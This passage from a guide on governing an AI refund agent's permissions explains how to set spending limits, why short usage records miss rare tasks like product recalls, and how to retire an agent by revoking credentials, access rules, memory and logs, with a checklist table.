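An organization can reduce an agent's limits as well as its permissions. Suppose 98 percent of the refunds that the shop's agent issued alone were for €60 or less. If the shop lowers the limit from €100 to €60, the most the agent can pay out in an hour falls from €2,000 to €1,200, but employees have to decide on one in every 50 refunds that the agent used to handle itself.

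Usage records are a poor guide to rare tasks. The agent needs permission to submit a refund plan when a manufacturer recalls a product. If recalls happen at random and once a year on average, the chance that none occurs in *t* days is

P(no recall) = e^(−*t*/365)

A 90-day record has about a 78 percent chance of containing no recall. A program that removes every permission unused for 90 days would therefore probably remove this one, and the shop would discover the loss during the next recall. Even a full year's record would have a 37 percent chance of containing no recall. Seasonal work causes a similar problem, since an agent may need a permission every December and never in the spring.

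Before removing an unused permission, the reviewer should ask the owner which task it was for. If the task still exists but the permission is dangerous, the shop can require a person to approve each use. If nobody can name a task, the shop can remove the permission and watch for refused requests, keeping a quick way to restore it.

The records can also make excess access look necessary. If the agent regularly reads a customer's whole order history when it needs only one order, the records will show frequent use of the permission to read that history. They will also show use of a permission when the agent was misled into using it. The reviewer should therefore use the records to find permissions worth questioning, and judge those permissions against the list of tasks from the design stage.

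### Retiring an agent

Suppose the shop replaces the refund agent with a new system. Switching off the old agent leaves behind its accounts, the permissions other services have given it and the information it has stored. Someone could then use a leftover credential without anyone noticing.

If a developer gives a new program the retired agent's name, `refund-agent`, any old access rule for that name will apply to it. The shop should delete the old rules and never reuse the name. Using a new name also keeps the two agents distinct in the logs.

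The logs have to outlast the agent, since a customer may dispute a refund months later. To interpret them, investigators will need the model's version, the instructions and the access rules from that time. But the logs also contain customers' personal data. The National Law Review article recommends reconciling the October practices' demand for detailed evidence with privacy duties, retention schedules and legal orders to preserve records before an incident happens. The shop can do this when it first registers the agent, and then follow the agreed periods at retirement:

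| Item | What the shop does | Evidence that it is done |
|---|---|---|
| Open work | Finishes the agent's open tickets or gives them to employees | An empty queue |
| Credentials | Deletes its SPIRE entry, its entry at the authorisation server and its pipeline bindings; revokes the payment key if nothing else uses it | Refusals when a tester requests an identity and a token |
| Grants held by other services | Asks the help desk and every other outside service for a list of the agent's accounts, tokens and keys, and cancels them there | Each service's updated list, and a refusal when a tester uses an old token |
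| Access rules | Removes every rule that names the agent and reserves the name | A search of the rules that finds no match |
| Memory | Deletes saved notes, conversations and search indexes, including copies that other agents can read, except what the shop must keep | A search for a known test note that finds nothing |
| Sub-agents | Keeps the payout agent, which also serves business customers, but stops it accepting work from the refund agent; retires any sub-agent with no other use | A refusal when a tester sends the payout agent a request in the old agent's name |
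| Logs | Stores them with the model version, instructions and rules, limits who can read them, and sets a deletion date | Somebody outside the original team can trace one old refund from the ticket to the payment |
| Register | Marks the agent as retired, with the date and the name of whoever checked the list | The completed entry |
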